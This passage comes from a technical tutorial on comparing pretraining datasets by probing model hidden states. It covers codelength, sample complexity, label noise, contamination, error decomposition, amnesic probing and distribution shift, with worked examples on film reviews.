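4. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

With blocks that end at reviews $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid z_j),$$

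where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Nobody has to send anything in practice. The experimenter trains the probes and adds up their losses on the next blocks.

Suppose the news and forum probes have these average losses on 1,600 reviews with two balanced classes:

| Reviews in the block | Labels used to train the probe | News, bits per label | Forum, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
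| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

For the first 800 reviews, the news backbone needs $100 + 90 + 140 + 160 = 490$ bits, and the forum backbone needs $100 + 60 + 100 + 180 = 440$. Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The forum backbone has the shorter code even though its probe is slightly worse with 400 labels, because the total includes the earlier blocks, where it needed fewer bits. The last block adds 200 bits for news and 336 for forum, which brings the totals to 690 and 776 and gives the news backbone the shorter code.

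Codelength therefore reflects how quickly a probe learns as well as how well it finally performs, but it still depends on the number of labels. When Whitney and colleagues used it to compare ELMo's three layers on part-of-speech tagging, the embedding layer had the shortest codelength with 461 labelled words and the longest with 474,838.

Voita and Titov found codelength more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe on ELMo's first contextual layer was more accurate than the probe on its second (97.48 against 97.31 per cent). With another seed, the second layer's probe was more accurate (97.48 against 97.38 per cent). The codelengths stayed well apart over all five seeds, at roughly 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on randomly assigned tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random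 tags took more kilobits to encode (302 against 173).

They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embedding layer were random. On part-of-speech tagging, first-layer accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained model and 95.7 for the random one, and the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The codelengths look much further apart than the accuracies partly because accuracy counts correct answers rather than errors. The random model's probe made 4.3 errors per hundred words against 2.2 for the trained model's, a larger ratio than that between the codelengths. On labelling phrases such as noun phrases, the ratio between codelengths was larger than the ratio between error rates.

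According to Voita and Titov, the online codelength minus the final probe's loss on the same labels measures the information needed to specify the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* with a proof that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. A small difference therefore guarantees a simple probe, but a probe can also be simple when the difference is large. The theorem would not cover a linear probe that still misclassifies many of its training reviews.

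The online code takes little compute. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the share sent so far, until the eleventh completes the dataset. The ten training sets add up to almost exactly the size of the full dataset, so one pass over all of them takes about as long as one pass over the full dataset. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) avoids retraining by updating a single probe as new labels arrive, while replaying some of the older ones. For tasks with different numbers of labels or classes, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the codelength obtained without a model by the online codelength. In the example with 800 reviews, this compression score is 1.63 for news and 1.82 for forum.

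### Setting a target loss

Whitney and colleagues object that accuracy at a single number of labels and codelength both rank backbones even when no probe has come close to solving the task. With 60 labels, for instance, the best MNIST probe had a loss of 0.70 nats. Guessing evenly among the ten digits gives 2.30, and a good classifier gets below 0.1. They propose first fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$, then measuring what it takes to reach it.

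Let $L(n)$ be the expected loss of a probe trained on $n$ labels. Their simpler measure, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels that reaches the target:

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\bigl(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

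On a plot, it is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. Unlike codelength, it stops growing once the loss stays at or below the target. If the available labels run out first, the experimenter can report only a lower bound.

In the reviews example, with a target of 0.5 bits, the forum backbone needs 200 labels and the news backbone needs 400. Calculated from the average loss in each block, the surplus is $50 + 10 = 60$ bits for the forum backbone and $50 + 40 + 40 = 130$ bits for the news backbone. With a target of 0.3 bits, the news backbone needs 800 labels and has a surplus of 250 bits. The forum backbone has not reached that target after 800 labels, and its surplus is already 296 bits. The ranking now depends on the target instead of the number of labels, but a target is easier to justify from the intended use.

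For MNIST, Whitney and colleagues set a target of 0.1 nats. The last three columns come from the experiment with 31,936 labels, and codelength and surplus are in nats:

| Representation | Codelength, 60 labels | Codelength, 31,936 labels | Labels to reach target | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 123 | 2,165 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| VAE | 94 | 4,898 | over 31,936 | over 1,705 |

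Even with 31,936 labels, the VAE representation has a slightly shorter code than the raw pixels, because its early advantage still outweighs its higher loss at that point. The number of labels needed to reach the target is known only roughly, because Whitney and colleagues tested only 20 training-set sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before. The raw pixels could have reached the target anywhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 labels.

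The target must also be attainable. No probe can get its expected loss below the uncertainty that remains about the label once the input is known, so a target below that would make both measures infinite. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the full labelled dataset and using its validation loss as the target. For an application, the target can come from the design requirements, such as 80 per cent per-frame accuracy on video.

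Whitney and colleagues' method of estimating both measures also assumes that more labels never make the probe worse. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this kind of assumption on 265 tabular datasets. About 14 per cent of the learning curves significantly broke one of two rules, that error never rises with more data and that each additional example helps less than the last. The figure was 27.9 per cent for MLPs and 5.3 per cent for logistic regression, the method behind most linear probes. Only a rise in error conflicts with Whitney and colleagues' assumption, so these figures overstate the problem for their measures. Hidden states may also behave differently from tabular data.

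For some linear classifiers, error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of coordinates, which would be 4,096 for the hidden states of a typical large model. An experimenter should therefore keep testing larger numbers of examples after the loss first meets the target, and report the number from which the loss stays below the target.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a target by subtracting the final model's test loss. Their measure is the codelength minus $n$ times that loss, and it estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from its training labels. Random labels give a value of zero on average. They developed the measure for fine-tuning. It cannot rank two backbones on its own, because a probe may absorb little either when the hidden states are useless or when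 they make the label so obvious that the probe has little to learn. The test loss distinguishes these two cases.

### One count or a curve

A single label count is the right choice when the intended use fixes the number of labels. A company that will only have 500 labelled reviews needs to know which backbone is better with 500. Whitney and colleagues accept this exception to their proposal. A single count also needs less tuning and gives one number that the experimenter can commit to before seeing results.

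Labels are usually the main expense, and anyone who has 500 can draw the curve from 10 to 500 without labelling more. Measuring at only one training-set size therefore saves only computing time. Whitney and colleagues built their MNIST curves in about a minute for each set of 20 training-set sizes, and the part-of-speech measurements took about an hour on one GPU.

Without a particular use in mind, there is no natural number of labels to choose. Zhu and colleagues found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, so scores "with all labels" from two studies can come from very different parts of the curve. Curves also show whether the number matters. It doesn't if the forum backbone is ahead at every count, but if the curves cross between 200 and 400 labels, as in the example, forum text is the better choice for someone with 100 labels and news text for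 someone with 1,000.

The best probe size can also change along the curve. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) therefore train linear and MLP probes side by side and combine their predictions of each new label. Probes that have predicted well get more weight, and the method allows for a switch from one probe to another as labels accumulate. This gives a single codelength for each backbone and removes the need to choose a probe size in advance. They also note that the order of the examples affects the codelength in theory, though it caused little trouble in their experiments. Using the same order for both backbones, or averaging over several orders, removes most of the risk that order will skew the comparison.

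A sensible default is to name one number of labelled reviews in advance for the main result, and also publish the curve of loss at smaller and larger numbers. The numbers should increase by a constant factor, for example from 100 to 200 to 400, since the loss usually changes fastest when labels are few. Both backbones should use the same reviews at each number. The smallest sets need several random draws, because 100 reviews can easily be unrepresentative.

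Each count of labelled examples must include those used for tuning. If a probe is trained on 100 reviews but its penalty is chosen using another 5,000, the result does not show what someone with only 100 labels could achieve.

### Equal counts, unequal labels

So far, both probes have learned from the same labelled reviews. Sometimes each pretraining dataset comes with its own labels, which an experimenter could use instead. Suppose a keyword rule labelled the news articles and got 20 per cent of them wrong, while forum users rated their own messages and got 5 per cent wrong. An experimenter who takes 1,000 labels from each source gets less information from the news labels, because more of them are wrong.

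For two balanced classes and random errors at a rate $\rho$, each label carries

$$1 + \rho\log_2\rho + (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits about the true class. This is 0.71 bits for the forum labels and 0.28 for the news labels, so the 1,000 labels carry at most about 710 and 280 bits. The forum probe has more than twice as much to learn from, whatever its backbone computes.

Errors in the test labels distort the result further. If a probe's true accuracy is $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is

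$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho.$$

Two probes that are both right 90 per cent of the time would score 86 per cent on the forum labels and 74 per cent on the news labels. The accuracy ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, would be 95 per cent for the forum labels and 80 per cent for the news labels. The 12-point gap between the probes' scores would come entirely from the people and rules that assigned the labels.

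Correctly labelled examples can still differ in how relevant they are to the test distribution. Donoway and colleagues consider a rule that applies to only some inputs. If learning it lowers the loss by $\Delta$ bits on each of those inputs, and they make up a fraction $\pi$ of the test distribution, the average loss falls by only $\pi\Delta$ bits. For example, if a set of labelled examples teaches the probe a rule that lowers its loss by 0.5 bits on one review in five, its average loss falls by 0.1 bits, however many examples the set contains.

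A few well-chosen examples can also be more useful than many ordinary ones. For instance, a handful of reviews that contain "not good" can show whether the probe should respond to "good" alone or to "good" together with its negation, which a thousand reviews without the word "not" cannot do.

### Labels memorised in pretraining

A pretraining dataset may contain the labelled examples. Suppose the forum dataset includes film reviews that end with a star rating. The forum backbone learns to predict the next token, so if a review is repeated often enough, the hidden state at the end of its text may indicate the rating that followed. A probe can then recover the memorised rating without relying on the backbone's analysis of the text.

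Overlap of this kind is common. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a report that between 1 and 45 per cent of the examples in widely used benchmarks also appeared in pretraining data. The effect depends heavily on how often the examples are repeated. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a language model with one billion parameters scored about 1 percentage point too high on benchmark questions that appeared four times in its pretraining data, and 19 points too high on questions that appeared 144 times. The effect of minor contamination had almost completely disappeared by the end of training.

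*Hubble* (2025) compared models pretrained with and without inserted test examples, and detected memorisation of examples that appeared only once. Memorisation rarely helped on other examples of the same task. On WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word refers to, the models trained on test examples became worse at unseen ones. They even did worse on memorised examples in a new format than on examples they had never encountered.

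These experiments tested the models' answers, not probes on their hidden states. A probe may be more sensitive, since it can be trained to detect a trace of the label too weak to change the model's output.

Overlap between the held-out reviews and only one of the two datasets can mislead the comparison. Suppose that both probes are 80 per cent accurate on reviews missing from their own datasets. If 10 per cent of the held-out reviews appear in the forum dataset with their ratings, and the forum probe gets 95 per cent of those right, it scores 81.5 per cent overall. Its 1.5-point lead comes entirely from memorised reviews.

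If a backbone's training data overlaps only with the probe's training reviews, the backbone can instead score too low. The probe may learn to rely on memorised ratings, which the backbone doesn't have for the held-out reviews.

Pretraining on a review's text can affect the probe's results even if the label was not included. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers pretrained models on benchmark inputs, either alone or with their answers. A backbone can memorise labels directly only if it trained on the answers, but training on the inputs may still give it more precise hidden states for those examples. In Whitney and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the VAE had trained on digits from the same dataset as the probe, while the photograph network had not. This may partly explain the VAE's early lead.

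### One common pool

To fix all these problems, both probes should be trained on one pool of labelled examples that appear in neither backbone's pretraining data. The labelling errors, the mix of easy and difficult reviews, and the accuracy ceiling are then the same for both.

An experimenter who trains both backbones can set the pool aside first and remove its reviews from both pretraining datasets. If the backbones already exist, the experimenter can search both datasets for long word sequences from each review, though this misses paraphrases and translations. If a review appears in either dataset, the experimenter should remove it from the pool for both probes so that they use the same examples. Reviews written after both datasets were complete are safer, and they are the only reliable choice if the pretraining data is not public.

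The rule applies to individual reviews, not to film reviews in general. If the forum dataset contains thousands of other film reviews, the comparison should measure what the backbone learned from them, because that is a legitimate effect of the dataset. It should exclude memory of a particular test review, which would not help with a new one.

The labelled examples should come from the same kind of text as the intended application. Each backbone would have an advantage on text like its own training data, partly because of shared vocabulary, so labelled news articles would favour the news backbone over the forum backbone. That is acceptable if the application also involves news. For a general comparison, a third source such as film reviews is fairer, and using two or three sources would show whether the ranking depends on the source.

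The experimenter should set aside the held-out split before drawing any training examples and use the same split at every point on the learning curve. With a pool of 20,000 reviews, 5,000 could be held out, leaving 15,000 for training and tuning. Each training set should include all of the next smaller one, so that each step along the curve only adds labelled examples.

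## What accuracy on held-out data shows

Each probe's accuracy on the held-out reviews is the main result of the comparison, but two probes can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. If a probe gets 18 per cent of the reviews wrong, the hidden states may not separate positive reviews from negative ones, or the probe may have been trained on too few labels. The backbone may also process new reviews less well than text from its own pretraining dataset.

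### Four sources of error

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the held-out error rate into four parts. They worked with linear probes on self-supervised image models, which learn from images without labels. Let $\Phi$ be the backbone's architecture, $\mathcal{F}$ the family of probes, $A$ the pretraining method, $U$ the pretraining dataset and $S$ the labelled examples. The formula uses four error rates:

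- $R_{U,S}$ is the ordinary held-out error rate, with a backbone pretrained on $U$ and a probe trained on $S$.
- $R_{A,S}$ is the error rate if the backbone had unlimited pretraining data of the same kind.
- $R_{A,\mathcal{F}}$ is the error rate if the probe had unlimited labels as well.
- $R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}$ is the lowest error rate that any backbone of this architecture could reach with any probe in the family.

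The held-out error rate is then

$$R_{U,S} = \underbrace{R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R_{A,\mathcal{F}} - R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{R_{A,S} - R_{A,\mathcal{F}}}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{R_{U,S} - R_{A,S}}_{\text{encoder generalisation}} .$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture and the probe family. Representation usability error comes from training the backbone on its pretraining task instead of the labels, and it is large when a linear probe cannot separate the classes. Probe generalisation error comes from the finite number of labels, and encoder (backbone) generalisation error comes from the finite pretraining dataset. A dataset comparison uses the same architecture and probe family for both backbones, so the approximation error cancels.

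Nobody has unlimited data, so Dubois and colleagues estimate these error rates by changing the images on which they train and test the probe. Images from the pretraining dataset stand in for the unlimited supply, and the same pretrained backbone serves for the first three estimates:

| Error rate | Probe's training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{U,S}$ | All pretraining images | New images |
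| $R_{A,S}$ | All pretraining images except 50,000 | Those 50,000 |
| $R_{A,\mathcal{F}}$ | All pretraining images | The same images |
| $R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}$ | None; a supervised model of the same architecture replaces backbone and probe | The supervised model's own training images |

One passage of the paper swaps the two subsets for $R_{A,S}$, but its algorithm uses the order given here. The 50,000 images are new to the probe but not to the backbone, so any extra error on them reflects the probe's generalisation. The test images in the top row are new to both. The estimates are rough, partly because a model's error on its own training examples tends to be too low.

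To apply this to film reviews, suppose the experimenter adds the text of 50,000 reviews, without labels, to both the news and the forum dataset before pretraining. A supervised model of the same architecture gets 1 per cent of its training reviews wrong, and the probes have these error rates:

| Probe's training reviews | Test reviews | News | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All added reviews | The same reviews | 14% | 8% |
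| 45,000 added reviews | The other 5,000 | 17% | 15% |
| All added reviews | Held-out reviews | 18% | 17% |

The news backbone's 18 points of error consist of 1 for approximation, 13 for usability, 3 for probe generalisation and 1 for encoder generalisation. The forum backbone's 17 points consist of 1, 7, 7 and 2, respectively. Unlimited labels would remove the probe generalisation error, reducing the error rates to 15 and 10 per cent and widening the forum backbone's lead from one point to five. With far fewer labels, the news backbone would probably have the lower error.

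### Results from 169 vision models

Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 pretrained vision models. Usability was once the largest source of error, but by 2023 probe generalisation accounted for more of the error in the best models. The number of labels therefore matters a great deal when comparing such models.

In a comparison of models from two self-supervised methods, SwAV and MSN, the number of labels used to train a linear probe changed which model scored higher. With all the labels in the ImageNet training set, the probe scored 76 per cent on the SwAV model and 74 per cent on the MSN model. With three labelled images per class, it scored 37 per cent on SwAV and 63 per cent on MSN. The SwAV model had lower usability error but higher probe generalisation error. The models differ in pretraining method and architecture, so the reversal is not the effect of a dataset.

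Dubois and colleagues explain the trade-off with two extreme cases. If a backbone gives every image the same hidden state, the probe cannot overfit, but it cannot learn to tell images apart either. If a backbone gives every image its own coordinate, the probe can fit the training labels perfectly without learning anything that applies to new images. Real models lie between these extremes, and the width of the hidden state affects where. In one model, reducing the number of coordinates from 1,536 to 384 lowered accuracy from 77.3 to 77.0 per cent when the probe was trained on all labels, but raised it from 49.6 to 57.9 per cent when it was trained on three labels per class.

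ImageNet-22K is a larger dataset that contains all of ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on it instead of on ImageNet-1K worsened both encoder and probe generalisation but could improve usability. A larger dataset may therefore look better or worse depending on how many labels the probe gets. The evidence is limited because few of the models differed in only one setting, and Dubois and colleagues warn that their analyses do not establish causes.

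They also acknowledge that their estimators work only if the probe's training data lies within the pretraining data. A common pool of reviews deliberately kept out of both pretraining datasets breaks this condition. Adding unlabelled reviews to both datasets, as in the example, satisfies it but changes the datasets being compared, so it is better suited to a separate diagnostic run.

With a common pool, the experimenter can still compare the probe's error on its training reviews with its held-out error. The training error then reflects both usability and encoder generalisation, and the gap between the two errors measures probe generalisation. This works only if there are many more labels than coordinates. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any 4,097 reviews perfectly, whatever their labels, so zero training error on 2,000 labels is not evidence of usability or encoder generalisation.

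### Reading a low score

Suppose the linear probe on the news backbone scores 58 per cent after training on 10,000 balanced reviews. The information may be absent, the backbone may encode it in a form that this probe cannot read, or the probe may need more labels. A different run tests each explanation:

| Explanation | Further run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | Train a large model directly on the review text, with the same labels | The large model also scores about 58% |
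| This probe cannot read it | Fit an MLP probe to the news backbone and to the untrained baseline | Accuracy rises much more on the news backbone |
| The probe needs more labels | Double the number of labelled reviews | Held-out accuracy rises |

Missing information about the label will rarely explain a difference in held-out accuracy between two backbones, because the hidden state at the last token almost certainly identifies the whole review. When that information is missing, usually either the text does not reveal the label or the experimenter chose a token before the relevant words.

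Changing only the probe size or only the number of labels can give misleading results. An MLP probe may fail because it has too few labels, and a linear probe may stay at 58 per cent accuracy however many it gets. The MLP probe therefore also needs testing with the larger number of labels. If the large model reaches 90 per cent on the text while every probe stays near 58 per cent, the next step is to try other layers.

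A linear probe can fail at one layer and succeed at a later one. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states at one layer of BERT, then deleted the directions that the classifiers used. They repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, and ran the rest of the network on the altered states. After deletions at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the linear signal from information that the linear classifiers could not detect.

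This recovery depends on the input. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word being probed, probes on later layers reached 33 to 42 per cent accuracy after deletion at the second layer, compared with 32 per cent for guessing.

### Decodable but unnecessary

A high score shows that the probe can extract the information, but not that the model uses it or ever needed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by effectively comparing datasets. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

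One dataset contained about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. The other was a random sample of the same size from the full collection, where tense varies. The models were then frozen, and MLP probes with 200 hidden units were trained to predict the tense of new sentences and whether the subject or object was singular.

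For one recurrent model, the tense probe scored 82.9 per cent after training on mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent after training on the past tense alone. Across four models and three properties, training on the random sample never gave accuracy more than 2.6 points higher. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so memorising words cannot explain these scores.

Much of the accuracy came from the word embeddings, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full collection, the same recurrent model's tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. The two smaller datasets still gave nearly equal scores, 63.8 and 63.1. The comparison had no untrained baseline, so training may explain little of even the 13 points above chance.

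They also built a synthetic task in which a model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. When they made the hidden state smaller, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the main task stayed the same, which suggests that wide hidden states have room for irrelevant information.

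So the news and forum probes could score equally well on sentiment even if sentiment was more useful for predicting one kind of text than the other. This matters less to someone who only wants to use the frozen hidden states. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probing can show what information those states offer a later application, regardless of why the states contain it.

### Removing the information

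To find out whether a model uses a property, an experimenter has to intervene. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues delete the property from the hidden states, as they did with part of speech, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. Since any deletion can do damage, they also delete the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives some of their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent, with the target word visible to the model:

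| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, original | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt word prediction. This shows only that the final prediction step doesn't depend on that information. When the target word was masked, deleting boundary information from the middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may use it there and still carry it to the last layer.

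Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion was about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance to the task, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) criticised the deletion step in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, which repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, the method deleted so many directions that deleting the same number at random reduced word prediction accuracy more. Accuracy fell to 14.6 per cent for detailed part-of-speech tags and 8.7 per cent for grammatical dependencies after the targeted deletions, and to 4.9 and 4.7 per cent after the random ones. The drops after targeted deletion are therefore not evidence that the model uses either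 property.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction between that class's average hidden state and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. When they applied these methods to the 12 part-of-speech tags, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 per cent to 86.9 with mean projection and 90.2 with LEACE, while random deletion left it at about 94. The model appears to use part of speech, but the loss is 4 to 7 points instead of the original 32.

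*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a different failure. If a property is correlated with others in the labelled data, the classifier may rely on those others instead. The first deletion can then damage features needed for the main task while leaving the property in place. For example, if most of the positive film reviews were of comedies, deleting "sentiment" might delete genre instead.

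Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data was unavailable. Incomplete deletion could explain a result in which nothing got worse, but deleting too much could not.

An experimenter could check whether the news and forum backbones use sentiment by applying mean projection to the hidden states of each. With two classes, this method deletes a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for positive and negative reviews. The experimenter would then measure the rise in next-token loss on the same text, using deletion of a random direction as the control. If loss rose only in the forum backbone, that would be evidence that only this backbone uses sentiment to predict that text, even if both probes had the same accuracy.

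### Decodable but not expressed

A model's outputs can also contain less information than a probe extracts from its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 factual questions to three language models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe on the hidden states did better than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The relative improvement averaged 40 per cent, and was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, so two models can differ greatly in how much of the extractable information appears in their outputs.

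For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, was 21.2 per cent accurate, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7 per cent. But the probe was trained on labelled questions and the output scores were not, so part of the probe's advantage over them may come from this extra supervision.

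*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar gap during pretraining. A language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix, called the readout, to score each possible next token. The readout starts with random weights and must also be trained. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining, a linear probe could tell whether the subject of such sentences was singular or plural with 93 per cent accuracy, up from 60 per cent before training. The model itself still preferred the correct verb only 50 per cent of the time, though it had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000.

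He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, a similar gap closed sooner, but the final losses were almost the same. Early in training, the outputs of news and forum backbones may therefore differ because of their readouts, even if their hidden states are equally informative.

The study also shows that a high probe score may owe little to pretraining. In one task, the model has to name the recipient in a text where one person gives something to another. A linear probe on Pythia-6.9B reached an accuracy of 0.928 before any pretraining, so pretraining could add at most about 7 percentage points.

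On questions about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, probes scored between 86 and 89 per cent before training and at least 99 per cent at the end, when the model's own answers were between 45 and 63 per cent correct. This gap may not reflect hidden knowledge because, as He and colleagues point out, the probe can learn a value for each number from its token and do the comparison itself. The test prompts pair numbers in new ways, but the individual numbers also occur in the probe's training prompts.

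In a dataset comparison, neither pretraining dataset deserves credit for accuracy that the untrained baseline also reaches.

### When fine-tuning ranks the backbones differently

Fine-tuning, which trains the backbone's weights together with the classifier on the labelled examples, can rank backbones differently than probing does. The standard example is the masked autoencoder, an image model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. It does poorly with linear probes but well after fine-tuning.

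Dubois and colleagues attribute this to usability error, which they found was high in generative models such as masked autoencoders. A model has to preserve an image's details to reconstruct it, but it doesn't have to arrange them so that a weighted sum can separate the classes. Contrastive methods, which train a model to give similar hidden states to altered versions of the same image, encourage linear separability more directly.

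Fine-tuning can make information usable by a linear classifier when a linear probe on the frozen hidden states could not extract it. In the earlier example of the verdicts on acting and script, a linear probe on the news backbone could predict whether they matched no better than chance. Fine-tuning could change the upper layers to compute the match, and a linear classifier would then label every review correctly.

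Even with unlimited labels, a probe can do no better than the best classifier for the frozen backbone. Fine-tuning also searches over the backbone's weights, so with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation it would reach the error rate that Dubois and colleagues define as $R_{\Phi,\mathcal{F}}$. This rate is the same for every backbone of the same architecture, so the pretraining dataset would no longer matter. With a realistic number of labels, the ranking of fine-tuned backbones depends on how well each one adapts, which a probe does not measure.

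Studies of language models have found similar disagreements. Tamkin and colleagues, cited by Elazar and colleagues, found that probing scores did not correlate with results after fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' study of corpus size, most probe scores stopped improving at much smaller corpora than most fine-tuning scores did. But the two measures can agree, as the name-only probes in Allen-Zhu and Li's study showed.

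The probe ranking is the relevant one for an application that will keep the backbone frozen, such as a monitor that reads its hidden states. If the application will fine-tune the backbone, the experimenter should fine-tune both backbones with the same labelled examples and procedure, then compare them on the same held-out reviews. An MLP probe may reduce the disagreement between the probe and fine-tuning rankings by using some nonlinear information, but it cannot replace fine-tuning because it leaves the backbone unchanged.

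## What accuracy under distribution shift shows

The OOD split tests how well a probe trained on film reviews does on text from another source, which accuracy on held-out film reviews does not show. The OOD score also depends on which features the probe learned to rely on, so a probe can fail on restaurant reviews even when the backbone exposes everything needed to classify them.

### A core feature and a shortcut

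Suppose two features help predict whether a review is positive. The core feature is approving language, which agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time in both film and restaurant reviews. The other feature is length. The film reviews come from a website where people wrote more about films they liked than about films they disliked, so length agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time in those reviews. In restaurant reviews it agrees 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Length is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the probe's training data but not elsewhere.

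The news backbone exposes both features to a linear probe, and the forum backbone exposes only the language. The probes reach these accuracies:

| Probe's training reviews | Test reviews | News backbone | Forum backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Film | 95% | 85% |
| Film | Restaurant | 50% | 85% |
| Restaurant | Restaurant | 85% | 85% |

If the two features make their errors independently, the best linear probe weights each feature in proportion to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often it agrees with the label. That gives 2.94 for length and 1.73 for language. Length therefore determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, and the news probe has the same accuracy as length alone. After retraining on restaurant reviews, the probe gives length no weight and matches the forum probe's accuracy.

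The news backbone scores 10 points higher on the held-out test and the forum backbone scores 35 points higher on the OOD test, yet the hidden states of both contain equally good information about restaurant reviews. The news probe scored 50 per cent because it relied on length, and a larger probe would have done the same, since nothing in the film reviews favours language over length. Someone who has only film labels and wants to classify restaurant reviews should still choose the forum backbone. But the OOD score alone would not justify concluding that the news backbone learned less about sentiment from its training text.

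### Three protocols

The rows of the table correspond to three protocols, where ID stands for in-distribution:

- **ID→ID:** train and test the probe on the original distribution. This gives the held-out score.
- **ID→OOD:** train on the original distribution and test on the shifted one. This gives the usual OOD score.
- **OOD→OOD:** train and test on the shifted distribution, using separate examples for each.

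The probe in the last protocol needs the same size, number of labels and tuning as the others. If it had only a tenth of the labels, its score could be low for that reason alone.

A low ID→OOD score with a high OOD→OOD score means the information is available under shift, but the probe trained on ID data cannot use it. If both scores are low, either a probe of this size, trained on this many labels, cannot extract the information from the shifted text, or the shifted labels are harder to predict from any source. Training a large model directly on the shifted text helps distinguish these explanations, as it does for a low held-out score.

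### A robot under seven shifts

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) used all three protocols on Pi0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on simulated tasks one after another, mixing in examples from earlier tasks. Under the original conditions, the model kept almost all of its skill at the earlier tasks.

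They then repeated the tasks with changes to the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, robot's starting position, wording of the instruction or sensor noise. Under these changes, success on a task often fell to about zero once the model had learned one or two more tasks.

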